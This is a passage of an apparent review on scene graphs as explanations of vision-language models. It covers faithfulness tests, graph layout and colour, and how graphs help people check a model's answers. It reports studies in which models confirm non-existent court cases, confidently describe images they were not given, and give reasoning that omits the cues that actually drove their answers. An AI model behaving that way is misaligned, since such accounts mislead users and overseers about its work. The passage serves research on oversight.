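Akyon and Temizel, whose SenBen model describes sensitive film content, argue that with scene graphs "the output is the explanation". They note that heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a VLM tend to be noisy, and that a written rationale does not point to a place in the image. A graph consists of separate claims, tied to boxes in the image, that a person or a program can check. It also separates detection from policy, so one platform can hide every frame whose graph contains a stabbing edge while another allows some of them, without either retraining the model.

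This argument is sound if a rule computes the decision from the graph alone. Suppose a program answers the question about the table by finding every triple of the form (x, on, table) and returning x. If the graph contains (plate, on, table), the program returns "a plate", and the triple and the rule together fully explain that answer. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and deleting the triple will always change the answer. However, this does not explain why the generator included the triple in the graph.

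Akyon and Temizel's own model does not compute labels such as "violence" from its graph, so the graph is not the reason for a label, though it may still describe the frame well. They separated the two tasks after finding that the training adjustments that improved the labels had almost nothing in common with those that improved the graphs. Separating them raised the average F1 for labels from 0.516 to 0.594. But the model can now assign a label that no edge in the graph supports, and this probably happens often, since the model finds only about a quarter of the annotated relations.

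*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues the opposite for models that produce text. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts new text word by word. It has no access to the activations or training data behind the first answer, so it cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they stand outside the process they appear to describe, and treats them as outputs like any other. In one of the paper's examples, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it confirmed cases that did not exist.

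The same objection applies to a post-hoc scene graph, because writing triples instead of prose gives the model no better access to how it reached its answer.

Sarkar goes too far in calling it theoretically impossible for such a text to reflect the mechanism. A VLM that writes a graph after its answer processes the same photograph with the same weights. If those weights led it to place the plate on the table when it answered, they may well do so again when it writes the graph, which would then match what the model used. Sarkar's argument shows that a match isn't guaranteed, so experiments are needed to find out whether there is one.

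The two positions are compatible because they concern different systems. Sarkar accepts explanations that come from a separate, deterministic mechanism, and a rule applied to a graph is one. Akyon and Temizel's claim therefore holds for decisions computed from the graph alone, but it does not follow for post-hoc graphs. An intermediate graph falls between these cases if the answering step also receives the photograph, because the model can then use the graph but does not have to.

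### Editing one triple

The most direct test of an intermediate graph is to change it and see whether the answer follows. For the example, the procedure is:

1. Give the VLM the photograph and the question, and save its graph, which contains (plate, on, table), and its answer, "a plate".
2. Replace (plate, on, table) with (book, on, table) and leave the rest of the graph alone.
3. Give the VLM the photograph, the question and the edited graph, and ask for a new answer.
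4. Record whether the answer is now "a book".
5. Repeat step 3 with the unedited graph, to see how often the answer changes by chance.

By design, the photograph contains no book. If the edit had put the glass on the table, the model could have got "a glass" from the photograph, so the new answer would not show that the model had used the graph.

The same edit cannot test a post-hoc graph, because the model gives its answer before the graph exists. A developer can put the edited graph into a new prompt and ask again, but the original prompt had no graph. The result therefore shows how the model responds to graphs in prompts, not what produced its original answer.

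Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 text-only language models. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one of them, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false checklist, and the checklist determines the score. Flipping an item on the list therefore implies exactly one new score. Somov and colleagues compared two measures:

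F_ID = share of cases in which the answer agrees with the model's own structure

F_Strong = share of cases in which it agrees both before and after the edit

The two scores would be equal for a model that always relied on its structure. On three of the four tasks, F_Strong was lower by roughly 20 percentage points on average. The most extreme result came from Qwen3-235B, the largest model, on a task that asks for the output of a short computer program. Its answers agreed with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but they agreed both before and after an edit in only 16%. A model that can work out the output directly from the program has little need for the trace, and a VLM that still has the photograph may likewise have little need for the scene graph.

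The gap largely disappeared when the model passed its structure to an external program that applied the rule. Firmer instructions to follow the structure helped only a little, while further training helped substantially. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for an interface where users repair the graph. But Somov and colleagues could correct the model's structure only where it was already wrong, and those cases may have been harder.

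None of these models received images. No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment on a VLM's own scene graph. Such an experiment could edit the graph as Wang and colleagues did to create training examples, by swapping and replacing its parts.

To see how to read such a test, take some invented numbers. A developer edits the graphs for 100 questions, and 60 answers change. In 100 reruns with unedited graphs, 10 answers change. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference and its 95% confidence interval are

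0.60 − 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.50 ± 0.11

or about 39 to 61 percentage points. Chance variation is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference, and the edits do influence the answers. The reruns also help to measure that influence. Up to 10 of the 60 changes might have happened anyway, so, leaving sampling error aside, the edits account for between 50 and 60 of them.

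These counts don't justify calling the graphs "50% faithful", because an answer can change without following the edit. If the model answers "a fork" after the edit to (book, on, table), the edit has changed the answer but not determined it, so the developer should count the "a book" answers separately. The 40 unchanged answers are also ambiguous. The model may have taken them from the photograph, which would be sensible when the graph contains a book that the photograph doesn't show.

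The test also cannot show that the original graph matched what the model perceived in the photograph. A model that answers "a book" has followed a triple it never produced, so it would presumably follow a graph from any source. And a user who gets one wrong answer cannot tell from an average over 100 questions whether (plate, on, table) caused that error.

Any change to a prompt can alter the model's answer, even if the meaning stays the same. An edit that preserves the meaning, such as replacing "beside" with "next to", would therefore be a stricter control than rerunning the same prompt.

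### Withholding the image

A developer can test whether an answer requires the photograph by asking the same question without it. If the VLM still answers "a plate", that answer did not require the photograph. The developer should also ask for the graph without the photograph. A model that still returns (plate, on, table) can write a plausible triple from the question alone.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 200 questions about images the models were not given. On average, they described details of the missing images, such as car number plates and medical diagnoses, without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most of the models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

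Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they reached with the images. This ratio needs care to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 70% with images on such a test would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

Chance does not fully explain how models answer correctly without images. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, without access to any X-rays. GPT-5.1 also did better when it received a question without its image than when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess.

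*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found almost the reverse with questions written to control for phrasing. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. Differences in models and question formats probably explain part of the contrast, so a developer has to run the test on the kind of questions the product's users ask.

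A model may have used an image even if its answer stays the same without it. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. Removing part of an image has a similar limitation. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly dropped image tokens, the pieces in which a VLM's language component receives an image. With 75% of the tokens dropped, the accuracy of two models on POPE, a test of whether particular objects are present, fell by only about 3%. The remaining tokens may have contained enough information to answer correctly.

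### Changing the image

A developer can also edit the photograph, for example by replacing the glass with a book, and regenerate both the answer and the graph. This works for post-hoc graphs as well, because the graph and the answer share the edited input. If the graph changes from (glass, on, table) to (book, on, table) while the answer is still "a plate", the answer is not responding to the part of the photograph that the graph describes. If both change to match the photograph, that is only weak evidence that the graph reflects what the model used, because a separate generator with no connection to the VLM would also have detected the book.

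*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to written explanations. It uses about 5,300 pairs of images, made from some 3,400 originals, in which the second image is a copy of the first from which an image editor has removed one object. Eight open VLMs answered the same question about both images in each pair. The study measured how far each model's answer shifted:

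shift = ½ Σ |p_before − p_after|

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability the model gives to each. If "a plate" falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and "a glass" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the shift is 0.5. The final score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the removed object. A high score means explanations tend to mention the objects that matter to the answer and omit those that do not.

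The average correlation was 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other for explanations written after the answer, and 0.200 and 0.129 for reasoning written before it. All four correlations are weak, and surprisingly, the later explanations scored higher. One might expect reasoning that comes first to have more to do with the answer, and prefer an intermediate graph to a post-hoc one for the same reason. But when the model writes a later explanation, its chosen answer is already in the prompt, which may make it easier to mention the relevant object.

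Scene graphs would need a modified version of this test. A graph that lists every object in the image includes the removed object whether or not it mattered, so the test is informative only for graphs limited to what the question requires.

The study included a control much like the harmless edit suggested above. For 500 images, the editor was told to preserve the content, so the image went through the same processing but kept its objects. When Qwen3.5-9B gave its explanation after the answer, it changed its answer in 3.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% when an object was removed. When it reasoned first, it changed its answer in 8.0% of the control cases and 13.8% of the removals. A developer who looked only at the 13.8% would have greatly overestimated the effect of removing an object.

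Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, choose each edit from the model's own explanation. When a model said it had identified a racket by its strings, they replaced the strings with a solid surface and asked again. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. An unchanged answer is not a failure if the new explanation no longer mentions the removed feature. For example, a model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognize it by the tyres and windscreen after the headlights are removed.

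On 300 image-question pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six VLMs for consistent responses, at 0.60 out of 1, and the worst model scored 0.44. Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 chose the features to edit and judged the responses, so the score depends on the choice of judge. Ding and colleagues count a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass means only that the edits revealed no inconsistency.

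*Interactive Semantic Interventions for VLMs* presents a tool that lets users make such changes to images and text and measure how much each contributes to the answer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, added marks to pictures of coloured polygons to suggest a wrong answer, without changing the polygons' colours. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures that it had answered correctly without the marks. It switched to the wrong answer on 44 of them, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning did not mention the marks. In one case it described a purple polygon as red, as if it had observed the colour.

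Rahimiakbar and colleagues then added a misleading written hint to the prompt. The number of wrong answers rose to 49, but only six of the explanations failed to mention either cue. The explanations had become more complete as the answers got worse, although 35 of the 49 still mentioned only the written hint and not the marks. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern on polygons. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced the silent errors on 40 pictures from six to zero, but the model still gave 39 wrong answers.

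A scene graph could include the marks as objects, but it cannot represent a hint in a question's wording. Every node and edge could therefore be correct even if the model took its answer from the hint.

Boxes and close-ups may also have little effect on the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. They either replaced the close-up with one of the wrong place or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on VStarBench, the test of small visual details from the previous section. Liu and colleagues trained the third model in the table with a reward for close-ups that contain just enough to answer the question.

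| Model | Wrong close-up | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.05 | 13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 1.64 | 8.20 |
| Model with the new reward | 3.66 | 17.80 |

The models still had the whole image, so they may have recovered from a bad close-up. An average can also hide changes when some answers become right and others become wrong. Even so, a box around the glass in an interface is not evidence that the answer depended on that part of the photograph. The third row suggests that training can strengthen the connection between the box and the answer, though the written reasoning remained far more influential.

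Most of these tests use questions with a correct answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that such questions make it impossible to tell whether a model reasoned unfaithfully or just found the question difficult. It therefore checks whether models follow their own stated rules, and reports that VLMs do not, although people follow theirs.

### Regenerating the graph

A developer can also keep one answer, "a plate", fixed and ask the model for the post-hoc graph 20 times with its usual random sampling. Suppose 11 of the graphs contain (plate, on, table) and the other nine contain (glass, on, table). These are incompatible accounts of the same answer, so at least nine must be unfaithful on this point. A user who saw only one graph would blame either the model's perception or its final step, depending on which graph they saw.

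Agreement between the graphs would prove much less, because a model can produce the same unfaithful graph every time, and normally will if the developer turns sampling off. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro questions about medical images that were not provided, repeating each question 200 times. The diagnoses varied, but serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. A triple that appears in every graph may likewise come from what the model associates with the question rather than from the image.

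### Comparing the graph with the model's activations

The last kind of test examines the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a photograph. A developer can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model represents the plate as being on the table, and then compare the prediction with the graph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trains probes to detect answers that do not depend on the image. It labels the training examples by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. The paper treats these labels as a proxy, because the output alone cannot show whether the model used the image.

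A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model used it. Attention weights, which indicate how much weight a model gives each part of its input, don't show this either. Agarwal points out that an image region can receive a lot of attention even when masking it would not change the answer.

Activation patching is closer to a test of faithfulness. It involves copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. A developer could run the VLM on a second photograph, with a book on the table, and copy the activations for the table into the original run. If the answer changed from "a plate" to "a book", that would show that it depends on those activations.

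According to Agarwal, researchers have developed such methods mainly for language models, and the methods do not yet transfer well to models that combine images and text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues transferred activations in VLMs. They could detect a misleading cue's influence from these activations whether or not the explanation mentioned the cue, but they do not conclude that the model recognized the cue as misleading.

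These methods all require access to the model's activations, which the developer of a closed VLM has but an outside overseer usually does not. The overseer can still withhold or change the image and regenerate the graph, but can run the edit test only if the system accepts an edited graph as input.

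## Drawing the graph: layout, zoom, dragging and colour

A faithful graph is of little use to an overseer who cannot read it. Participants in the Berlin workshop only asked for zooming, dragging and colour, but graph-drawing researchers have measured the effects of some design choices. In many of their experiments, people answer questions about paths through networks that do not describe a picture, whereas the reader of a scene graph compares short labelled statements with a photograph. Designers therefore have to check how far each finding applies to scene graphs.

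### Lists, drawings and matrices

The simplest way to show the correct graph of the example photograph is a list of its triples:

- (woman, holding, plate)
- (woman, beside, table)
- (glass, on, table)

A node-link diagram of the same graph has four labelled circles. An arrow marked "holding" runs from the woman to the plate, and another marked "beside" runs from the woman to the table. A third, marked "on", runs from the glass to the table.

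The list is probably easier to read here. A user can compare one line at a time with the photograph. A list also fits on a phone and works with software that reads text aloud. But a list becomes awkward when a question involves several relations of one object. To find everything connected with the table, the reader has to scan both ends of every triple, which is quick with three triples but much slower with 21, the average in Visual Genome. In the drawing, all the table's edges meet at its node.

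Grouping the list by object makes it easier to search in one direction. *Seeing is Believing (and Predicting)* (2025), which uses VLMs to predict what people in a scene will do next, converts scene graphs into a flattened JSON format that it describes as "more human-readable". Each object's entry includes its relations to other objects, so the example would become "woman: holding plate, beside table" and "glass: on table". A reader can quickly see what the woman is doing, but still has to search the ends of the lines to find what is on the table.

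An adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column for every node. In this version the rows are subjects and the columns are objects:

| | woman | plate | table | glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **woman** | | holding | beside | |
| **plate** | | | | |
| **table** | | | | |
| **glass** | | | on | |

Thirteen of the 16 cells are empty. A graph with 35 objects, the Visual Genome average, would need 1,225 cells for about 21 relations.

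*Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) compared node-link diagrams with matrices. Each of the 557 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw only one of the two forms. The network had 258 cooking ingredients as nodes and 1,090 edges between ingredients that recipes often combine. Each person did two or three of the 14 kinds of task, mostly with time limits of 10 to 60 seconds.

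People with the diagram did better on most questions about connections. They had a large advantage when asked whether a highlighted ingredient was connected to a named one, the task closest to checking a triple. Okoe and colleagues suggest that an edge in a diagram leads the eye from one node to the next, while readers of a matrix must trace along a row and a column, but they add that nobody has yet demonstrated this. Matrix users took less time on average to find the length of a path, but only because many of them gave up early.

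Two of the results are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. It lists finding the common neighbours of two nodes as a task on which diagrams did better, then says that matrices did better on it. It also says in one place that diagrams and matrices had similar results on memory, and in another that diagrams did better.

Whether diagrams or matrices work better also depends on the graph's size and density. Okoe and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) tested random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes on seven tasks. Diagrams were better for questions about connections in small graphs with few edges. Matrices were better for large, dense graphs, although they did poorly when the reader had to follow a long path. In *Matrices or node-link diagrams*, Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006) used models of engineering products with 8 to 50 nodes,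 which is closer to the size of a scene graph, and report that their experiments confirm earlier comparisons.

Scene graphs are usually small and have few edges, so designers have little reason to choose a matrix. These experiments did not include a list of triples, so the choice between a list and a diagram rests on the reasoning above. An interface can easily offer both, since both come from the same data.

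### How many nodes to show

The film graphs in SenBen average 3.4 objects, few enough for a reader to take in all of them. Visual Genome graphs average 35 objects. Drawing attributes as separate nodes would raise that average to 61 nodes, so a designer should keep attributes inside the object's label, as in "wooden table".

Another way to reduce the number is to show only the part of the graph around one object, called an ego network. *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations* (Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of drawing one. In the example, the table's direct neighbours are the woman and the glass, so a drawing centred on the table would leave out the plate, even though the user wants to know why the model answered "a plate". A better rule is to show the objects named in the question and the answer, along with their direct neighbours.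 This keeps all four objects in the example and would remove a lamp on the far side of a larger room.

When a rule hides some objects, a user who sees no plate in the drawing can't tell whether the model's graph lacks one or the interface has hidden it. These possibilities have opposite implications for where to look for the error, so the interface should show how many objects it has hidden and let the user display them.

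Users seem to like having this control. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of a computer vision model that identifies birds. Their 24 participants varied in their knowledge of machine learning and of birds, and all had an academic or research affiliation. Each participant spent about two minutes on each of 12 mock-ups, which combined three types of explanation (a heatmap, a bar chart of bird parts, and a set of important image regions) with four forms of presentation. One form was static, one had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation, one let users point at a part to see its name or location, and one let them edit the bird and watch the explanation change.

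Half of the participants said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Eight used it to remove information and seven to add information gradually. A slider for a scene graph needs a measure of importance. The model's confidence is unsuitable because it would hide the doubtful triples, which most need checking.

A graph also takes effort to read, even when it is useful. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave people a graph for overseeing an AI agent that writes software. They used it mainly to inspect the project's structure and follow the agent's work, and kept using the chat window to give instructions. Interpreting the graph took attention, which is a reason not to open every answer with 35 nodes. People may divide their time differently when the graph describes a photograph rather than a software project.

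### Layout

Purchase's experiment is the best evidence that layout affects how well people read a graph. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), she drew one graph of 16 nodes and 28 edges in ten ways, as five pairs of drawings that each differed mainly in one feature. Fifty-five computer science students answered three questions about each drawing: how long the shortest path between two nodes was, how many nodes they would have to remove to separate the two, and how many edges they would have to remove to do the same.

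The table gives the average number of errors over the three questions and the average total time, apparently in seconds. The first number in each cell is for the drawing that designers would expect to be easier.

| Feature | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Few or many edge crossings | 0.29 / 0.80 | 66 / 140 |
| Few or many bends in the edges | 0.24 / 0.53 | 67 / 81 |
| High or low symmetry | 0.29 / 0.31 | 56 / 68 |
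| Wide or narrow angles between edges | 0.36 / 0.38 | 77 / 68 |
| Close or loose fit to a grid | 0.36 / 0.36 | 71 / 77 |

Crossings had by far the largest effect, more than doubling the time and raising the error rate from about 10% to 27% of questions. Bends significantly increased errors, and low symmetry significantly increased time. The other two features had no significant effect on either measure.

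The result for crossings comes from only two drawings of one graph. The drawings also differed somewhat in other ways, but the one with many crossings had fewer bends and more symmetry, so those features don't explain why it was harder. People also seem to prefer fewer crossings. In *Which picture do you prefer?*, 79 people each compared ten pairs of drawings and chose the one with fewer crossings 65% of the time.

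The sizes of the graphs show how far this applies to scene graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example photograph | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| SenBen average | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Visual Genome average | 35 | 21 | 0.6 |
| Sample from Yang and colleagues' pipeline | 22 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Purchase | 16 | 28 | 1.75 |
| Okoe and colleagues | 258 | 1,090 | 4.2 |

Scene graphs have fewer edges per node than either of the networks in the experiments. Any graph with fewer than nine edges can be drawn without crossings, so a crossing in the example or in a typical film graph is a fault in the layout. However, scene graphs have words on their edges, and overlapping words may do as much harm as crossing lines. Purchase's experiment did not test this.

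Many layout programs work by minimising a quantity called stress. A common version is

stress = Σ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / dᵢⱼ²

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes, xᵢ is the position of node i on the screen, and dᵢⱼ is the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes i and j. The stress is low when nodes that are a few steps apart in the graph are also close together on the screen. Mooney, Miller and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular criteria since the 1980s, and the widely used programs GraphViz and NetworkX can both minimise it.

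The correct example graph is a chain that links the plate to the woman, the woman to the table, and the table to the glass. Its stress is zero if the program places the four nodes in a straight line at equal distances. This drawing is tidy but doesn't reflect the layout of the photograph, where the plate may be only a few centimetres from the table. Many scene graphs also have unconnected pieces. A graph with 35 objects and 21 relations has at least 14 pieces. The formula gives no distance between pieces because no path joins them, so the program has to place them by some other rule.

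A designer can instead put each node at the position of its object in the photograph. The user can then find the glass in the same place in the graph and the photograph, and a relation such as "left of" matches how the nodes are arranged. But objects that touch or overlap in the photograph, like the woman and the plate in her hand, will have overlapping nodes, so the program would have to move them apart while keeping their rough positions. This layout seems the better starting point for a small scene graph, though it still needs testing with readers.

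Distances between nodes can mislead readers in either layout. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (Saket, Simonetto and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that changing the distance between nodes changes how many groups people think they see. If a program places the plate next to the table to save space, a hurried reader may assume that the two are related, a mistake the drawing should help to find.

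A layout should also keep nodes in place when the graph changes slightly. Adding the false triple (plate, on, table) to the correct graph turns the straight line into a triangle with the glass attached to one corner. If the program minimises the stress again, several nodes will move, and the user has to find them again before noticing that only one edge is new. Fixed positions make the new edge obvious. Nodes should also stay in place between video frames, so that when a person puts down a plate, the person's node does not move to the other side of the diagram.

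The direction of an edge is part of its meaning, so the design of the arrows matters too. Holten, Isenberg and colleagues (2011), in *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge*, tested several alternatives to the standard arrow, including animated lines and lines that taper towards one end. In an earlier study they also tried lines that change from green to red, which would be a poor choice for a scene graph that uses the same colours to mark right and wrong triples.

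### Zoom and panning

Zooming makes small labels legible, and panning moves the visible area across a drawing that is too large for the screen. Whether a scene graph needs either depends on its size. Dividing a panel of 800 by 600 pixels equally among the nodes gives each one a square about 346 pixels wide in the example and 117 pixels wide in a graph with 35 nodes. Both leave room for a short label. With 258 nodes, each square is only 43 pixels wide, too narrow for most words.

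Okoe and colleagues let all participants zoom and pan because some tasks were impossible otherwise. They did not test a version without these features, so their results do not show how much the features helped. They observed that the diagram required less zooming than the matrix to make the nodes legible.

*Vipera* (2025), a tool that helps people look for problems in a model that generates images, comes closer to the Berlin proposal. An old VLM, LLaVA v1.5, produces a scene graph for each generated image, and the tool combines the graphs into one zoomable diagram. Five people each tried a version without the diagram and then one with it, so any difference might come from practice. The second version added the diagram and its zoom together, so the comparison cannot separate the value of zooming from that of the graph.

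Click records do not settle the question either. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built *CommonsenseVIS*, a system for examining how a language model answers common-sense questions, and logged how ten experts used it. The experts spent much of their time selecting and zooming in on points in a crowded scatter plot, perhaps because zooming was useful, or perhaps because the plot was unreadable without it.

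Zooming also removes context. A user who enlarges the table and the glass until they fill the panel no longer sees that the woman is holding the plate. The first view should therefore show the whole selected graph with legible labels, and a button should return the user to it. For most scene graphs, zooming into the photograph is likely to be more useful than zooming into the graph. VLMs tend to have trouble with small objects, and a user checking whether there is a glass on the table needs to enlarge that part of the photograph.

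### Dragging

Readers can drag nodes to repair a bad layout. Okoe and colleagues offered dragging to users of the node-link diagram because it is sometimes hard to tell whether an edge ends at a node or passes behind it. This can happen even in the four-node example. If the nodes are in a line (plate, woman, table, glass) and the graph also contains the false triple (plate, on, table), a straight edge from the plate to the table passes behind the woman node and covers its edges to both objects. The user can drag the woman node upwards to make all three edges visible.

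As with zooming, Okoe and colleagues did not compare people who could drag nodes with people who could not. Lin, Huang and colleagues asked people to sketch graphs on a tablet from written lists of connections, with some nodes marked as more important than others. Even with these markings, avoiding crossings was the most important principle in the resulting sketches. This agrees with Purchase's findings and suggests that a program that avoids crossings will often do what users would have done by hand. The user in the example would not have had to move the woman if the program had drawn a curved edge around her instead of a straight one through her.

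Dragging has a risk specific to scene graphs, because a user who moves the plate away from the table might believe that this has corrected the model's mistake. Only the layout has changed, and the edge still represents the plate as being on the table. The interface should make moving a node look different from editing a triple, and should keep nodes where the user puts them until they ask for the original layout.

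### Colour

The workshop participants wanted colours to mark both the type and the importance of nodes and edges. Reviewers of a graph may also want to mark which triples are correct. These three meanings are separate, and each can be shown without colour.

| Meaning | Possible use of colour | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Blue for people, grey for furniture | A shape or small icon |
| Importance or confidence | Darker edges for higher confidence | Thicker lines or a written value |
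| Correctness | Red for a triple that a reviewer has rejected | A cross and the word "rejected" |

Using one colour for two of these meanings confuses users. If dark green stands for high confidence, a user may assume a dark green (plate, on, table) is correct, even though the model can be confident and wrong. Using colour to show correctness is particularly risky because someone or something has to decide what is correct, and a user's new photograph has no annotated graph to compare with. If an edge is green because a second program produced the same triple, the legend should include that explanation.

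CommonsenseVIS uses colour clearly in its scatter plots but ambiguously in its view of a single question. In the scatter plots, the user can colour the points either by correctness, in red and green, or by type of relation, in a different set of colours. Only one scheme is active at a time, so each colour has one meaning. In the view of a single question, green marks both the right answer and the background of the words that most influenced the model, so a green word may have pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues asked their ten experts about the whole system and did not test whether the colours confused them.

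The review screen in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test for models that drive cars, uses position and line style to separate different kinds of information. The colour of a solid arrow in the scene graph shows the type of effect something has on the car. A dashed arrow joins two objects that share a hidden common cause. Small green, amber or grey chips outside the graph show the state of the review.

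Red and green are a poor pair because the most common forms of colour-vision deficiency make them hard to tell apart. Okoe and colleagues tested all their participants for colour blindness because the study's diagrams marked nodes in green and purple. The largest study of colour choice in AI explanations did not find that better colours solved the problem.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested part of CUE, a theory about how people understand explanations. The 455 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, included 78 who reported a visual impairment, 55 of them with colour blindness. Each participant looked at 16 images with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced an image classifier, judged whether the classifier was right, and rated their own confidence, effort and efficiency. The heatmaps used three colour maps: BWR and Coolwarm, which run from blue to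 red, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

The impaired group reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency with every colour map. Labarta and colleagues express each gap as a rank-biserial correlation, r. With ties excluded, r is the probability that a random unimpaired person gave a better rating than a random impaired person, minus the probability of the reverse. An r of 0.52 therefore means that the unimpaired person gave the better rating in 76% of pairs.

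| Colour map | Confidence gap | Effort gap | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cividis did not close the gaps. Labarta and colleagues also conclude that it made some of them worse than BWR did, but this is less certain. They give the same group sizes for all three colour maps, so a larger gap should have a smaller p-value. Yet the confidence gap is larger for Cividis, with a p-value of 0.0016, than for BWR, with a p-value below 0.0001. The simplest explanation is that the Cividis figure is based on far fewer answers than stated. A rough calculation from the p-values, treating the two sets of answers as independent, puts the difference between the two gaps at about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

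The colour maps also made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did impairment. But the participants were right only 51.4% of the time, which is close to guessing, so the task was unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy. Their average confidence was 73%, so the impaired group's lower confidence may have been a better match for their accuracy, even if the extra effort was a disadvantage.

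A scene graph names its objects and relations in words, so it should depend less on colour than a heatmap, which depends on it entirely. This holds if colour only repeats what a label, shape or line already shows. A designer should start with a version that is readable in black and white, add colour for one meaning, and then test the result with people who have colour-vision deficiencies, even if the palette is reputed to be accessible.

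### Linking nodes to image regions

Grounding gives each node a bounding box, but keeping every box visible would clutter a photograph of 35 objects. The interface can instead show an object's box when the user points at its node, and highlight the node when the user points at the object.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested a close equivalent. In their bar charts, pointing at the name of a bird part placed a dot on that part of the photograph. In the heatmaps, pointing at the image showed the name of the nearest part. Participants rated this version significantly better than the other three for connecting the image with the words. They also preferred it overall to the static version and to the one with an editable bird. Eighteen of the 24 said they liked it, and eight found it a quick way to learn the part names.

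These results probably transfer well, because matching a word to a place in a picture is the same task for a glass as for a wing. However, Panigrahi and colleagues report people's ratings and comments, and found no significant difference between the four versions in how well people felt they understood the model. They also prepared the explanations themselves, whereas a VLM may put a box in the wrong place, and a link would then send the user to the wrong object. A correct box can also expose a false triple, as when a plate is listed as on the table but its box is around the woman's hand.

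Editing the bird was more difficult. Users could change six parts, each with two options, which gave 64 possible images. Changing one part could alter the prediction and several parts of the explanation at once. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which change had caused which effect. To cope, participants in 61 of 72 trials changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. Still, 20 participants found the editable version useful for understanding roughly how the model worked, and six used it to clear up a misunderstanding about the static explanation.

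An interface for scene graphs could let users edit the photograph in the same way, for example by swapping the glass for a book. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one change at a time and limiting the number of options. They also advise making the first, static view sufficient for people who do not want to interact. In the example, that view could be the photograph beside the three triples, with a diagram available on request.

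They warn that interactive features may increase misplaced trust, because users could keep changing the image until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. Their study did not measure whether this happens.

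## Whether graphs help people judge a model's answer

A readable graph helps with oversight only if people who have it judge the model's answers better than people who don't. Researchers have to measure this carefully, because an explanation can make people trust a model more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Verification accuracy is the share of a model's answers that a person correctly judges to be right or wrong. It counts both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and an explanation can make people better at one and worse at the other. In an invented example, a VLM answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. One group of users sees only the answers, and another also sees a scene graph with each.

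| | Answer only | Answer and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 86 |
| Verification accuracy | 72% | 78% |

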